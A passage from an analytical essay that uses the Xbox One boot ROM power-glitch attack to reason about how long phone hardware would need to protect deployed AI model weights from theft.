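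The security researcher Markus Gaasedelen took control of the Xbox One's boot ROM, the first code the console runs, by briefly disturbing the processor's power supply. Microsoft cannot replace this code with an update because it is built into the chip. OpenCritic's *The Xbox One, Once Dubbed Microsoft’s “Most Secure Product Ever”* reports that the attack gives access to the security processor and makes it possible to decrypt games and system software.

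The attack requires difficult hardware work and does not affect the later Xbox One S and One X, according to TweakTown's *12 years after release, the Xbox One has finally been hacked*. A report on 3DTested, which appears to repeat another outlet's article, says that nobody had hacked the Xbox One's successors either.

Microsoft designed the Xbox One's security as a whole, supplied the system software and approved the games, whereas Google depends on several other companies to secure each Widevine phone. But control by one company is not enough to keep a device secure, since Sony had similar control over the PlayStation 4 and people still broke its security. Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The “Unhackable” Xbox One* notes that other consoles of the period were also broken before the Xbox One.

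The Xbox One may also have been a less attractive target. It sold less well than Microsoft had hoped, and many of its games were available on PCs, where they were easier to copy. Nobody can tell how much of its 12-year record came from good design and how much from people having less reason to attack it.

A console has another advantage that a model lacks. A copied Xbox game normally needs an Xbox, and each person who wants to play one has to get around the protection on their own console. If that takes difficult hardware work, most customers won't do it. Stolen weights run on any computer with enough memory, so one successful attack is enough for everyone who gets a copy.

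Even so, a phone would not have to resist attack for as long as the Xbox One did. If free models catch up with a general-purpose AI model on a phone within a year, hardware that resisted every attack for two years would protect that model until after it had stopped being worth stealing.
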